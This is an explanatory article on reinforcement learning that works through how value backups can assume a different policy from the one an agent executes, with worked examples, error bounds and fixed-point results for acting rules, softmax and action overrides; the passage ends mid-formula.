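# When a reinforcement learning agent's value estimates assume a different policy from the one it follows: mismatched backups and acting rules in safety proposals

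## What are a value backup and an acting rule, and how can they disagree?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number it receives from the environment after each action. In most methods, one part of the agent estimates how much reward each available action will lead to in the long run, and another part uses these estimates to choose an action. A designer can change either part without changing the other, and many proposals for safer agents change only how actions are chosen. For example, the agent might settle for an action that is good enough, stay close to what a trusted person would do, or avoid gambles, or an outside mechanism might replace any action that looks dangerous. But an estimate of long-run reward depends on an assumption about how the agent will act later. If the designer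 changes how the agent acts but not that assumption, the agent will be using estimates of the reward it would get if it acted differently from how it actually does.

### Values and policies

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes it as a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible rewards, and a function that gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

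Take a delivery robot with two decisions to make. At the depot it can choose a detour, which earns 6 and ends the trip, or it can go out onto a ledge, which earns nothing yet. On the ledge it can walk ahead for a reward of 10, or step aside and fall for a reward of −10, and either one ends the trip. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, and a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

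G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, going out onto the ledge and then walking ahead returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the detour returns 6.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The state value v_π(s) is the expected return from state s for an agent that follows policy π, and the action value q_π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following π from then on. Both values depend on π, so they can differ between two robots facing the same ledge. For a robot that always walks ahead, the ledge has a state value of 10 and going there has an action value of 9. For a robot that steps aside one time in five, the ledge has a state value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and going there has an action value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is less than the value of the detour.

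The most common reason for a robot to step aside is exploration, because an agent cannot learn the value of an action it never tries. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random among all the actions, including the best one. With two actions and ε = 0.4, this gives the four-to-one split above. ε-greedy is an example of an acting rule, which turns value estimates into the actions the agent executes. The executed policy is the policy that results in the environment from the acting rule and any outside interference.

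### Three backups

The estimates come from a backup, an update that computes the value of an action from its reward and the estimated value of the next state. It works because returns nest: the return from now on is the next reward plus γ times the return after that. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then moves its estimate Q(s, a) a little way towards a target,

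Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [target − Q(s, a)],

where α is the step size. The target needs a figure for what s′ is worth, and that figure depends on how the agent will act from s′ onwards. The policy that the target takes for granted at this point is the assumed policy. Three well-known methods differ in nothing else.

| Method | Target | Assumed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) | always take the action with the highest estimate |
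| Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next | the executed policy, one sample at a time |
| Expected Sarsa | r + γ Σ_b π(b ∣ s′) Q(s′, b) | whatever policy π the designer writes in |

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, uses a max backup, meaning that its target uses the highest next-state value. Sarsa is named after the five items it needs: state, action, reward, state, action. On the robot's ledge route, with correct estimates for the ledge itself, Q-learning's target is always 9. Sarsa's target is 9 on trips where the robot walks ahead and −9 on trips where it steps aside, for an average of 5.4. Expected Sarsa, given the four-to-one policy, has a target of 5.4 every time. *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* (Van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues, 2009) presents this lower variance as the method's main advantage, because it permits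 larger step sizes and so faster learning. Sutton and Barto point out that Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning if it is instead given the policy that always takes the highest estimate.

An agent is matched if its value backup assumes the policy it follows, and mismatched, or a hybrid, if the backup assumes a different policy. The ε-greedy robot is matched when it learns with Sarsa and a hybrid when it learns with Q-learning. With Q-learning, it prefers the ledge because it estimates a value of 9 for the ledge and 6 for the detour. Under the ε-greedy policy it follows, the ledge is worth only 5.4, so the detour, still worth 6, is the better choice.

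John (1994) made this point in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, a one-page AI conference paper, which says that the best move may not be optimal for an agent that has to keep exploring. Sutton and Barto also credit John with introducing, under a different name, the method they later called Expected Sarsa. They say they did not know of John's work when they set the method as an exercise in the first edition of their book.

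### Walking along the cliff

The standard demonstration is a gridworld from Sutton and Barto. The agent walks from a start square to a goal square, with a cliff between them along the bottom edge of the grid. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, and the agent acts ε-greedily with ε = 0.1.

Q-learning learns the values of the optimal policy, which follows the cliff edge. The agent takes that path and occasionally falls off when it makes a random step. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward per episode. Sutton and Barto report the returns only as curves over 500 episodes, on a scale from −100 to −25, and Q-learning's curve is below Sarsa's.

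On an edge square, one of the four moves leads over the cliff, so an agent that moves at random 10% of the time has a 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 chance of a random fall at each step. The expected penalty is 2.5 for each step along the edge, before counting the walk back from the start. Moving up a row adds one step up and one down, for a total penalty of 2 however long the cliff is. The detour is therefore better for an agent that will keep taking random steps. The max backup leaves out the 2.5 because its assumed policy never takes a random step.

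The original plot is weak evidence. *More on Control* (2026), a set of McGill University lecture slides, reproduces an earlier draft of the figure, whose caption describes a single run smoothed over ten successive episodes. Van Seijen and colleagues provide better evidence. They ran the same task with the same ε and averaged the first 100 episodes over 50,000 runs, and 100,000 episodes over 10 runs. In the results that Sutton and Barto adapt from them, Expected Sarsa beats Q-learning at every step size. The gap remains after 100,000 episodes, when Q-learning's return no longer depends on the step size, so too little training cannot be the cause. Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that training actually lowers Q-learning's return for a while, because Q-learning first finds paths far from the cliff and then moves them closer to the edge, which improves the planned path but reduces the reward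 collected.

### When the mismatch goes away and when it stays

Sarsa is an on-policy method, which means it evaluates the policy that makes the decisions. Q-learning is off-policy because it evaluates one policy, the target policy, while another, the behaviour policy, generates the experience. Off-policy learning does not fully explain the problem in the cliff example.

Given the pair (s, a), the reward and next state don't depend on who chose the action or why, so a max backup can learn from the steps of an exploring agent, a conventional controller or a human expert. The behaviour policy only determines which pairs are updated. As long as every pair continues to be updated and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, Q-learning's estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal action values. If the designer then switches exploration off and deploys the agent, it takes the highest-valued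 action in every state, as the backup assumed, so its acting rule matches its backup. The mismatch that matters is between the policy the backup assumes and the one the agent finally runs with, regardless of which policy produced the training data.

Reducing exploration gradually has the same effect as switching it off. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, studied acting rules that try every action infinitely often in every state but become greedy in the limit. One such rule sets ε to c/n, where n counts the visits to the state and c lies between 0 and 1. ε goes to zero, but the sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, so the agent never permanently stops trying any action. Under such a rule, both Sarsa and Q-learning converge to the optimal values and an optimal policy. In the cliff example, both methods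 would end up walking safely along the edge.

Reducing exploration over time does not undo the falls that happen during learning, though. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *On-Policy Learning*, a section of their AI textbook, warn that an exploring off-policy learner does not learn the value of the policy it is following, and that ignoring what the agent actually does can be dangerous where there are large negative rewards. This hardly matters for a simulated robot, but it might for a physical robot on a ledge.

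If the agent keeps an exploratory acting rule permanently, however, that rule can change which action is best. Singh and colleagues give a small deterministic example with three states and a discount of 0.9. From the middle state, action r is worth 75.8 and action l is worth 74.9 if the agent never explores. If it explores half the time, r leads too often to a serious mistake one step later, so l becomes the better action, worth 58.8 compared with 58.6 for r. These differences are small, but Singh and colleagues note that they can be larger in other environments.

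They also study permanent rules that choose actions by rank, giving the top-ranked action a fixed probability, the next one a fixed probability no higher than that, and so on. ε-greedy selection with a constant ε is one such rule. They prove that under these rules Sarsa converges to a unique fixed point, a set of value estimates that the backup leaves unchanged, and that ranking actions by those estimates gives the best policy the rule allows. Ranking them by the optimal values, as Q-learning does, does not always give that policy. In the delivery robot example, ranking detour above ledge gives an expected return from the depot of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5.4 = 5.88, while Q-learning's ranking, with ledge above detour, gives 5.52. More training would not close this 0.36 gap, because the Q-learning estimates are already exact for the policy they assume.

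The theorem requires a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and step sizes that go to zero. Singh and colleagues find the second requirement somewhat self-contradictory, because the agent explores forever but eventually learns nothing from exploring. The theorem also does not cover acting rules whose probabilities depend on the size of the estimates, not only their order.

The extra rule can also be an override from outside the agent. The agent submits one action, and a supervisor or a safety filter (a mechanism outside the learned policy that replaces actions it classifies as unsafe) executes another. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, which would include the override. Whether the backup also treats it that way depends on whether the update credits the submitted action or the executed one. A filter that remains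 after training causes a lasting mismatch if the backup ignores it, and a filter used only in training can also cause one after the designer removes it.

### Three senses of coherence

A hybrid may look incoherent, but the word can mean at least three things.

The most direct criterion is accurate values, meaning that the estimates equal the average return the executed policy obtains. The robot with the max backup fails because it values the ledge route at 9 but collects 5.4 on average. With Sarsa, it passes once its estimates have converged.

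An agent is plan-consistent if it later does what its earlier choice assumed it would do. The robot with the max backup is not, because it goes out onto the ledge assuming it will walk ahead, and then steps aside on one trip in five. A plan-consistent agent can still have inaccurate values, as when a robot always walks ahead but overestimates the reward there as 12. Sutton and Barto see a dilemma here for every method that learns control, since the method seeks values that assume optimal behaviour later on, but the agent has to behave non-optimally to find them.

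The loosest sense is rationalisable behaviour, meaning that the executed policy, or the policy the agent submits before any override, is optimal for some problem that can be stated. Sutton and Barto give an example in their proof that learning still works under a permanent exploration rule. They move the randomness into the environment, which discards the agent's submitted action with probability ε and draws another at random. The best that any agent can do in this new environment is the best that an exploring agent can do in the original. So a matched ε-greedy robot, which prefers the detour, is an ordinary maximiser in an environment that sometimes replaces its actions with random ones.

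This last demand is easy to meet on its own, because every policy is optimal for a problem in which all rewards are zero. It is meaningful only when somebody would want the problem solved. The hybrid robot can also meet it in a sense, because going out onto the ledge and walking ahead is optimal in a world without random steps. But the robot takes a random step on two moves in five.

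## How large is the error, and when does it change a decision?

The delivery robot with the max backup values the ledge route at 9 but collects 5.4 from it on average. On one trip in five, it steps aside on the ledge and loses 20. Its average loss there is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which one step of discounting reduces to 3.6, the difference between the two values. The same calculation works for any two policies in any Markov decision process.

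### The performance difference formula

Call the assumed policy π and the executed policy μ. The advantage of an action is A_π(s, a) = q_π(s, a) − v_π(s). It is the gain from taking a once in state s and then following π, compared with following π all along. A negative advantage is an amount the agent gives up. The performance difference formula adds up the advantages along the path that the executed policy takes:

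v_μ(s₀) − v_π(s₀) = E_μ[A_π(s₀, a₀) + γA_π(s₁, a₁) + γ²A_π(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here E_μ is the average over trips on which the agent starts in s₀ and follows μ. According to *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023), Kakade and Langford gave one of the first statements of the formula in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

The proof is short, and *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) has it in this notation. Because q_π(s, a) is the expected reward plus γ times the value of the next state, the average advantage at step t equals the average of

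r_{t+1} + γv_π(s_{t+1}) − v_π(s_t).

We multiply this by γᵗ and add over all steps. The rewards add up to v_μ(s₀), the return of the executed policy. The value of every later state appears twice with the same discount, added at the step that enters the state and subtracted at the step that leaves it, so these terms cancel. The only value terms left are −v_π(s₀) and a final term, which discounting shrinks to zero. In a task that ends after a fixed number of steps, the final term is zero because no reward follows the end, so the formula also holds without discounting.

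Each advantage assumes that the agent departs from π only once. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) raises this objection to using the action gap (the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state) to measure how far apart two policies are. The sum of advantages avoids this problem because, if the agent departs from π again in the next state, the next term accounts for it.

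The sum runs over the states that the executed policy visits, which Kakade and Langford stress is important. Advantages that are small on average over the states one policy visits can be large over the states another visits. A designer who checks the values only in states the assumed policy visits may never see the states where the executed policy loses most.

*Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the formula in terms of backups. Applying the executed policy's backup once to the assumed policy's values can change the value of each state. The error equals the discounted sum of these changes over the states the executed policy visits. On the robot's ledge, one such backup lowers the value from 10 to 6, which is again the loss of 4.

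### A bound on the loss

If the assumed policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, and every term in the sum is zero or a loss. Suppose an acting rule gives up at most ε on average in every state, as measured by the optimal action values. (This ε is an amount of return, not a probability of exploring.) The total loss is then at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 100, so a rule that gives up half a point in every state can lose 50 points in total. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, sketch another proof, in which the agent follows the rule for some number of steps and then acts optimally. Each extra step under the rule adds at most a discounted ε to the loss.

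A better-known bound, from Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, covers errors in the estimates themselves. If an agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, and its estimates of the optimal action values are wrong by up to ε, it can lose up to 2ε/(1−γ). The factor of 2 arises because the estimate for the best action may be ε too low while the estimate for another is ε too high. In a hybrid with a max backup, by contrast, the estimates can be exactly right for the assumed policy, and the loss then comes from the acting rule alone.

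Because ε is an average, the bound doesn't show how the losses are spread. With γ = 0.99, compare a rule that gives up 0.1 at every step with one that gives up 100 on one step in 1,000 and nothing on the rest. Both give up 0.1 per step on average, which lowers the expected return by 10. But the second has nearly a 10% chance of making at least one 100-point mistake in its first 100 steps. If the 100 stands for a broken robot or an injured person, a designer would want to know which rule the agent follows, and can't learn that from the bound or the expected return.

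Kearns and colleagues give a version of the bound that accounts for mistakes separately. If a rule picks an action within λ of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, it loses at most (λ + 2δV_max)/(1−γ), where V_max is the largest possible size of a return. With rewards of up to 10 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 1,000. Even if λ is zero, a mistake rate of one in a thousand then allows a loss of up to 200. Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, derive a bound with a similar term for a recommender system that discards items whose scores miss a threshold. The term is the rate at which the filter discards all the good items, multiplied by the largest loss a single action can cause.

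Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can lose little discounted return and still fail at the task. If γ = 0.9 and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, that reward is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much. The bound can also be far too high, because the worst state determines ε even if the agent almost never visits it.

### Road or Bridge

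The next example has two steps and no discounting. At the first step, the agent chooses between Road, which leads to a certain reward of 8, and Bridge, which leads to a state with two actions. One gives a reward of 10 and the other gives −100. At both steps, the acting rule takes the top-ranked action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.

A max backup values Bridge at 10 because its assumed policy never takes the −100. The executed policy gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1 from Bridge. The hybrid agent ranks Bridge first and earns 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 8 = −0.1. The matched agent values Bridge at −1 and ranks Road first, so it earns 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 7.1. Both agents are equally likely to slip, and they differ only in the policy their backups assume after Bridge.

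The performance difference formula should give the same earnings. The optimal policy earns 10 from the start. Taking Road loses 2 of this, and on the far side of Bridge the rule loses 0.1 × 110 = 11 on average.

| | Hybrid agent | Matched agent |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked first action | Bridge | Road |
| Given up at the first step | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Given up at the second step | 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 | 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 |
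| Expected earnings | 10 − 10.1 = −0.1 | 10 − 2.9 = 7.1 |

Judged by the optimal values, the matched agent gives up nine times as much as the hybrid at the first step. It does better overall because giving up this 1.8 keeps it out of a state where it would lose 11. Si and Wei likewise observe of their recommender that a policy that is optimal given restrictions on its later actions can still show a loss when measured against the unrestricted optimal values. So a designer can't improve an acting rule just by reducing what it gives up in each state separately.

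With two steps and no discounting, the multiplier 1/(1−γ) becomes 2. The largest loss in any state is 11, so the bound is 22, about twice the hybrid's actual loss of 10.1.

### When the ranking survives

The max backup overestimates Bridge by 11 but does not overestimate Road. Its estimates for the two differ by only 2, so the error reverses their order.

Suppose Road also led to a second choice, with a best action that pays 8 and another that pays −102. The executed policy would then get 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−102) = −3 from Road, making Bridge the better route at −1. The max backup would overestimate both routes by 11. The hybrid's error about Bridge would be the same as before, but its choice would now be correct. A bias that is the same for every action in a state doesn't affect which action looks best. The order of two actions reverses only when the difference between their biases exceeds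 the estimated gap between them.

In the original problem, if the agent takes the lower-ranked action with probability δ, Bridge is worth 10 − 110δ, which is more than Road's 8 when δ is below about 1.8%. At 1%, the max backup overestimates Bridge by 1.1, but the hybrid still ranks the two correctly. At 2%, Bridge is worth 7.8 and the hybrid's ranking is wrong, but its expected return is only about 0.2 lower than the matched agent's. At 10%, its expected return is 7.2 lower.

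The error from a mismatch doesn't average out, and it can be larger than the gap in value between two actions. Under the executed policy, Road is 9 points better than Bridge, but the hybrid ranks Bridge first every time. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes how updates pass bias back from state to state, which can make a clearly worse action look optimal if it leads to a heavily biased region. Noise affects decisions differently. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a large gap between two actions makes the wrong choice worse but also less likely, and the 2016 work likewise finds that noise does the most harm when the gap is about as large as the noise.

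In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) studied DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network, on Atari games. DQN's estimates ended up well above the returns that its final policies collected. In two games where the overestimates were extreme, the agent's score fell as they set in. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the drop to overestimates that differ between states and actions, and say that uniformly higher values would not have hurt the policy.

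The DQN errors have a different cause from the Bridge error, though. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation as an estimate above the true value of the greedy policy, which is the policy the estimates assume. It arises because a max over several imprecise estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues reduced it by having one network choose the next action and another estimate its value, and scores improved. Their fix would not help the Bridge agent, because its estimate of 10 is exactly what a greedy policy would get.

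### Too high or too low

The performance difference formula also gives the direction of the error. Once a max backup has converged, the policy it assumes is optimal, so no action has a positive advantage. Its values are therefore either exact or too high for any policy the agent might execute.

The error goes the other way if the agent evaluates a weak policy accurately and then acts greedily on the result. The value of a state under π is an average of its action values, so the highest action value is at least as large. Every term in the formula is therefore zero or positive, and the agent collects at least as much as it estimated. Underestimating can still lead to a bad choice. If the backup assumes a policy that picks at random, Bridge is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45, and a greedy agent takes Road for 8. It would have collected 10 by taking Bridge, because it would have chosen the better action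 on the far side.

A greedy agent can often do well with the values of a very weak policy. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed exact values for 155 deterministic tasks, most of them from Atari and other video games. Acting greedily on the values of a uniformly random policy was optimal in 104 of them. The tasks lasted at most 200 steps, and Laidlaw and colleagues shortened some to keep the number of states manageable. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), added random repeats of the agent's actions. Acting greedily on the random policy's values still got at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible return to the optimal one in more than half of the tasks.

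*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy always works in one class of problems. In these problems, each action always has the same outcome in a given state, no two paths lead to the same state, and the only reward comes at the end, for a correct answer. A language model that solves a mathematics problem word by word fits this description. The value of an action under the random policy is then the chance that random choices from there on produce a correct answer. This chance is zero exactly when no correct answer is reachable, so an agent that always takes the highest value never enters a dead end if it can avoid one. The values can still be far too low. If a first choice is followed by two more, each among four options, and only one combination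 gives a correct answer, the first choice has a value of 1/16, although the greedy agent gets 1 from it. The proof doesn't cover Road and Bridge, where the rewards differ in size.

A measured value error can include both the effect of a policy mismatch and estimation error. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a robot controller in which a planner chooses the actions while the backup evaluates a simpler policy. If the planner performs better, accurate values for the simpler policy would underestimate the planner's returns. But in the four simulated tasks they plotted, the estimates exceeded even the simpler policy's own returns, by 15% to 2,159%. This excess is estimation error, which persists partly because the planner seldom visits the states where following the simpler policy would expose it.

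### Rankings, differences and thresholds

How much an error matters depends on how the acting rule uses the values. A greedy rule uses them only to pick the action with the highest value. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) relies on this when it changes the backup to widen the gap between the best action and the others. The resulting values differ from the usual ones, but the best action stays the same, and performance improved in the experiments.

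Some acting rules also depend on how much the actions' values differ. He and colleagues want varied answers, so in practice they sample actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with the actions' values, instead of acting greedily. Adding 11 to every value would not change these probabilities, but multiplying every value by 11 would make the rule nearly greedy.

A rule that compares each value with a fixed threshold, as a satisficing agent does, needs the values themselves to be right. Suppose an agent accepts any first action worth at least 5, and still slips one time in ten at the second step. In the original problem, the max backup's values of 8 and 10 both pass, so the agent may take Bridge, which is worth −1. In the version where Road also has a bad second action, both routes pass again, although they are worth −3 and −1. A greedy rule would have picked the better of the two.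 If the values are too low, the agent turns down good actions. In the mathematics example, a threshold of 0.5 rules out a first choice that leads a greedy agent to certain success.

Si and Wei warn that a learned score can rank items well even if the gaps between scores aren't calibrated, and that a threshold tuned under one policy may fail under another, because the filter changes which states come up later. Their recommender therefore adjusts the threshold continually. It loosens the threshold whenever the filter has removed every item in a set that looks good on the available feedback, and otherwise tightens it a little, so that the rate of such misses approaches a chosen target. The item with the best score always survives the filter, so a greedy selector would choose the same item whatever the threshold.

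## Is it enough to make the backup match the acting rule?

The obvious way to fix a mismatch is to back up the value of what the agent will do instead of what a maximiser would do. Expected Sarsa allows this, because the designer can choose any policy for the target. But the acting rule uses the value estimates to choose actions, so the right policy for the target depends on the estimates, which in turn depend on that policy. A matched agent therefore needs a set of values that is correct for the policy those values produce. Such a set might not exist, or there might be several.

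### When there is exactly one solution

Let ⊗ stand for the step in which the backup turns the action values in the next state into a single number. For a max backup, ⊗ takes the highest value. For a matched agent, it takes the average, weighted by the probabilities the acting rule gives the actions. The values have to satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ ∣ s, a) ⊗_b Q(s′, b),

where R is the expected reward, P is the probability of each next state, and the sum runs over next states.

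Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, show that the backup has exactly one fixed point if ⊗ is a non-expansion, meaning that when two sets of action values differ by at most d for every action, the two results also differ by at most d. The maximum, minimum, median and mean all qualify, as does any average with fixed weights. The backup then multiplies the result by γ, so estimates that differ by at most d before a backup differ by at most γd after it, which makes the backup a contraction. With γ = 0.9, 50 backups reduce a difference of 100 to about 0.5, so the starting estimates soon have little effect. There cannot be two fixed points, because a backup would have to leave both unchanged and also move them closer together.

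Singh and colleagues prove that Sarsa has a unique fixed point under rank-based acting rules by showing that these rules are non-expansions. They show that taking the highest value is a non-expansion, as is taking the second-highest, the third-highest and so on. A rank-based rule averages these values with fixed weights, so it is a non-expansion too.

That may be surprising, because the agent's behaviour under such a rule can change abruptly. Suppose the agent takes its top-ranked action with probability 0.9, and the estimate for Bridge rises from just below Road's 8 to just above it. The probability of choosing Bridge jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. But the two actions are worth almost the same, so the average hardly changes. It is 7.999 when Bridge is worth 7.99 and 8.009 when Bridge is worth 8.01.

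The uniqueness proof holds even if the rule doesn't favor higher-ranked actions. For example, an agent that always takes its second-ranked action has exactly one set of accurate values. Singh and colleagues need higher-ranked actions to have higher probabilities only for their other result, that the agent's ranking gives the best policy the rule allows.

### Softmax and self-fulfilling estimates

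Rank-based rules don't include Boltzmann softmax, one of the most common acting rules, which picks each action with a probability proportional to e^{βQ(s, a)}. With β = 0 the agent picks at random, and with a very large β it is nearly greedy. The rule is smooth, but the average action value under it is not a non-expansion. Suppose β = 1 and two actions are worth 2 and 0, so the average is 1.76. If the better action's value rises by 1, to 3, the average rises by 1.10, to 2.86. The average rises by more than 1 because the agent also picks the better action more often. If γ is close to 1, discounting doesn't cancel the extra 0.10.

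A task with one decision is enough to produce several solutions. At each step, the agent can leave, which earns 0 and ends the task, or stay, which earns 0.2 and brings it back to the same choice. With γ = 0.98, staying forever is worth 0.2/0.02 = 10. A matched softmax agent needs a value Q for staying that satisfies

Q = 0.2 + 0.98 × p × Q, where p = e^{βQ}/(e^{βQ} + 1) is the probability of staying.

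With β = 1, this equation has three solutions. Staying can be worth 0.52 to an agent that stays 63% of the time, 2.99 to one that stays 95% of the time, or 9.98 to one that almost never leaves. Each value is accurate for the agent that acts on it. For example, an agent that expects to leave soon sees little value in staying, so it does leave soon. Repeated backups converge to 0.52 from an initial estimate of 0, and to 9.98 from an initial estimate of 10. With β = 0.5 the only solution is 0.44, and with β = 2 the only solution is almost 10.

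In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) published what they believe was the first example of this kind. It has two states, one of which ends the task, two actions and a discount of 0.98. Two fixed points coexist for a range of β. When they ran Sarsa on it with β = 16.55 and a constant step size of 0.1, the estimates never settled, because random variation in the updates kept moving them between the two fixed points.

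The problem seems to be uncommon. Asadi and Littman also repeated softmax backups on 200 randomly generated decision processes. In 8 of them the backups had not settled after 1,000 rounds, and 3 had more than one fixed point.

Their remedy is an operator called mellowmax,

mm_ω(x₁, …, x_n) = (1/ω) log[(e^{ωx₁} + … + e^{ωx_n})/n].

Mellowmax approaches the mean as ω goes to 0 and the maximum as ω grows. If every value rises by at most d, every exponential grows by a factor of at most e^{ωd}, so the result rises by at most d, and mellowmax is a non-expansion. To keep the acting rule matched to the backup, Asadi and Littman use one whose expected value equals the mellowmax value. This rule is softmax with a separate β for each state, which the agent recomputes from its current estimates. On the same 200 random problems, the mellowmax backups always settled, and no problem had a second fixed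 point.

A single solution is not necessarily a good one, though. In the stay-or-leave task, mellowmax with ω = 1 gives staying a value of 0.44, slightly below the worst of the three softmax solutions. With ω = 10, the value is 6.6. Guaranteed convergence doesn't ensure a high reward either. In a simulated taxi task with several passengers, Asadi and Littman found that Sarsa with ε-greedy exploration, which has a unique fixed point, rarely delivered all the passengers. Ordinary softmax did far better, about as well as mellowmax. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) also reports that DQN got higher test scores when softmax replaced the max in its targets. The paper derives a bound on performance even though the softmax backup isn't a contraction.

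### An override that leaves no solution

Unlike the stay-or-leave task, an example in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) has no accurate values for the agent to settle on. In this example, the override depends on the policy the agent submits. The backup uses the next executed action, so it matches the acting rule, and the agent submits whichever action has the highest value.

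There is one state with three actions, which we can call Stop, Fall and Continue. Stop earns 2 and Fall earns −2, and both end the task. Continue earns 1 and returns to the same state. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The override acts only if the agent submits Continue with probability 1, in which case it executes Fall instead.

Suppose the agent submits Continue with some probability p below 1, and Stop otherwise. The override stays inactive, and Continue is worth 2 + 0.8/(1 − 0.9p), which is at least 2.8. (The formula in the paper's appendix contains an algebra error, but the conclusion is the same.) Continue is better than Stop, so the agent should always submit it. But if it does, the override executes Fall on the next step, and Continue is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. Stop is now the best action, but if the agent submits Stop, the override is inactive and Continue is better again, so no policy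 is greedy for its own values.

The backup fails the non-expansion test here because its result jumps when the estimate for Continue crosses 2. Just below 2, the agent submits Stop and the next state is worth 2. Just above 2, the agent submits Continue, but the override executes Fall and the next state is worth −2. With a rank-based rule, two actions swap places when their values are equal, so the average doesn't jump. In this example, the swap triggers an action worth 4 less.

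A gradual override would restore a solution. If the mechanism's probability of replacing Continue were equal to p, then Continue and Stop would both be worth 2 at p ≈ 0.47, and the agent could mix them without preferring either. But a greedy agent that breaks ties in a fixed way would not find this mixture.

Langlois and Everitt also state a general theorem that if a consistent set of values exists, it is unique and learning converges to it under the usual conditions on step sizes. This is too strong, because the stay-or-leave task with softmax meets the conditions but has three consistent sets. The proof assumes that the agent would choose the same next actions under its current estimates as at the fixed point, which needn't be true when the rule's choices depend on the estimates. The paper's result for Q-learning still holds because the max is a non-expansion.

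### Why thresholds make learning oscillate

Suppose a program keeps updating the estimate for Continue in small steps, each time assuming the greedy choice and the override's response to it. When the estimate is below 2, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the estimate rises. When the estimate is above 2, the target is −0.8, so the estimate falls. If the steps shrink over time, the estimate settles at 2, but the submitted action keeps switching between Stop and Continue. This estimate is wrong for both policies, since Continue is worth 2.8 under one and −0.8 under the other. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this combination of settled estimates and an oscillating policy as chattering.

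The same thing can happen under any acting rule that switches between actions of unequal value when an estimate crosses a threshold. For example, it can happen to an agent that accepts any option worth at least 5, if accepting an option lowers that option's value below 5.

When the agent has no separate table entry for each action in each state, even ε-greedy selection can cause oscillation. In a 1996 example by Gordon, which *Does DQN Learn?* (2022) restates, groups of states share their estimates, so Sarsa has only three numbers to learn. The shared estimates average over the states the agent visits, so a change in the policy also changes the values being learned, and both oscillate. According to *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), Gordon later proved that the estimates stay within a bounded region in a version of Sarsa that holds its policy fixed during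 each episode. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) notes that this region can be large.

The 2019 paper also reviews results for smoother rules when estimates are linear in a set of features. If the action probabilities change continuously with the estimates, at least one fixed point exists. If they also change slowly enough, Sarsa converges to a unique one. Softmax probabilities change slowly when β is low, but a low β also makes the agent act more randomly. With β lowered to 0.5, the stay-or-leave task has only one solution, in which the agent leaves 45% of the time.

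### Planning for permanent noise

If a designer knows exactly how an agent's actions will go wrong, the matched problem can be easy to solve. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) studies an agent that follows its own choice with probability 1 − α and otherwise draws an action from a fixed policy π₀. The goal is to find the best choices given that this noise will continue. As in Sutton and Barto's proof, the noise is treated as part of the environment, so the problem has a unique optimal value. Littman and Szepesvári had already shown that John's agent, which must pick at random 5% of the time, fits their framework.

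Shani and colleagues bound how far the agent can fall short of an optimal agent without noise. If its value estimates are wrong by up to δ, the loss is at most

αL/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − α)γδ/(1 − γ),

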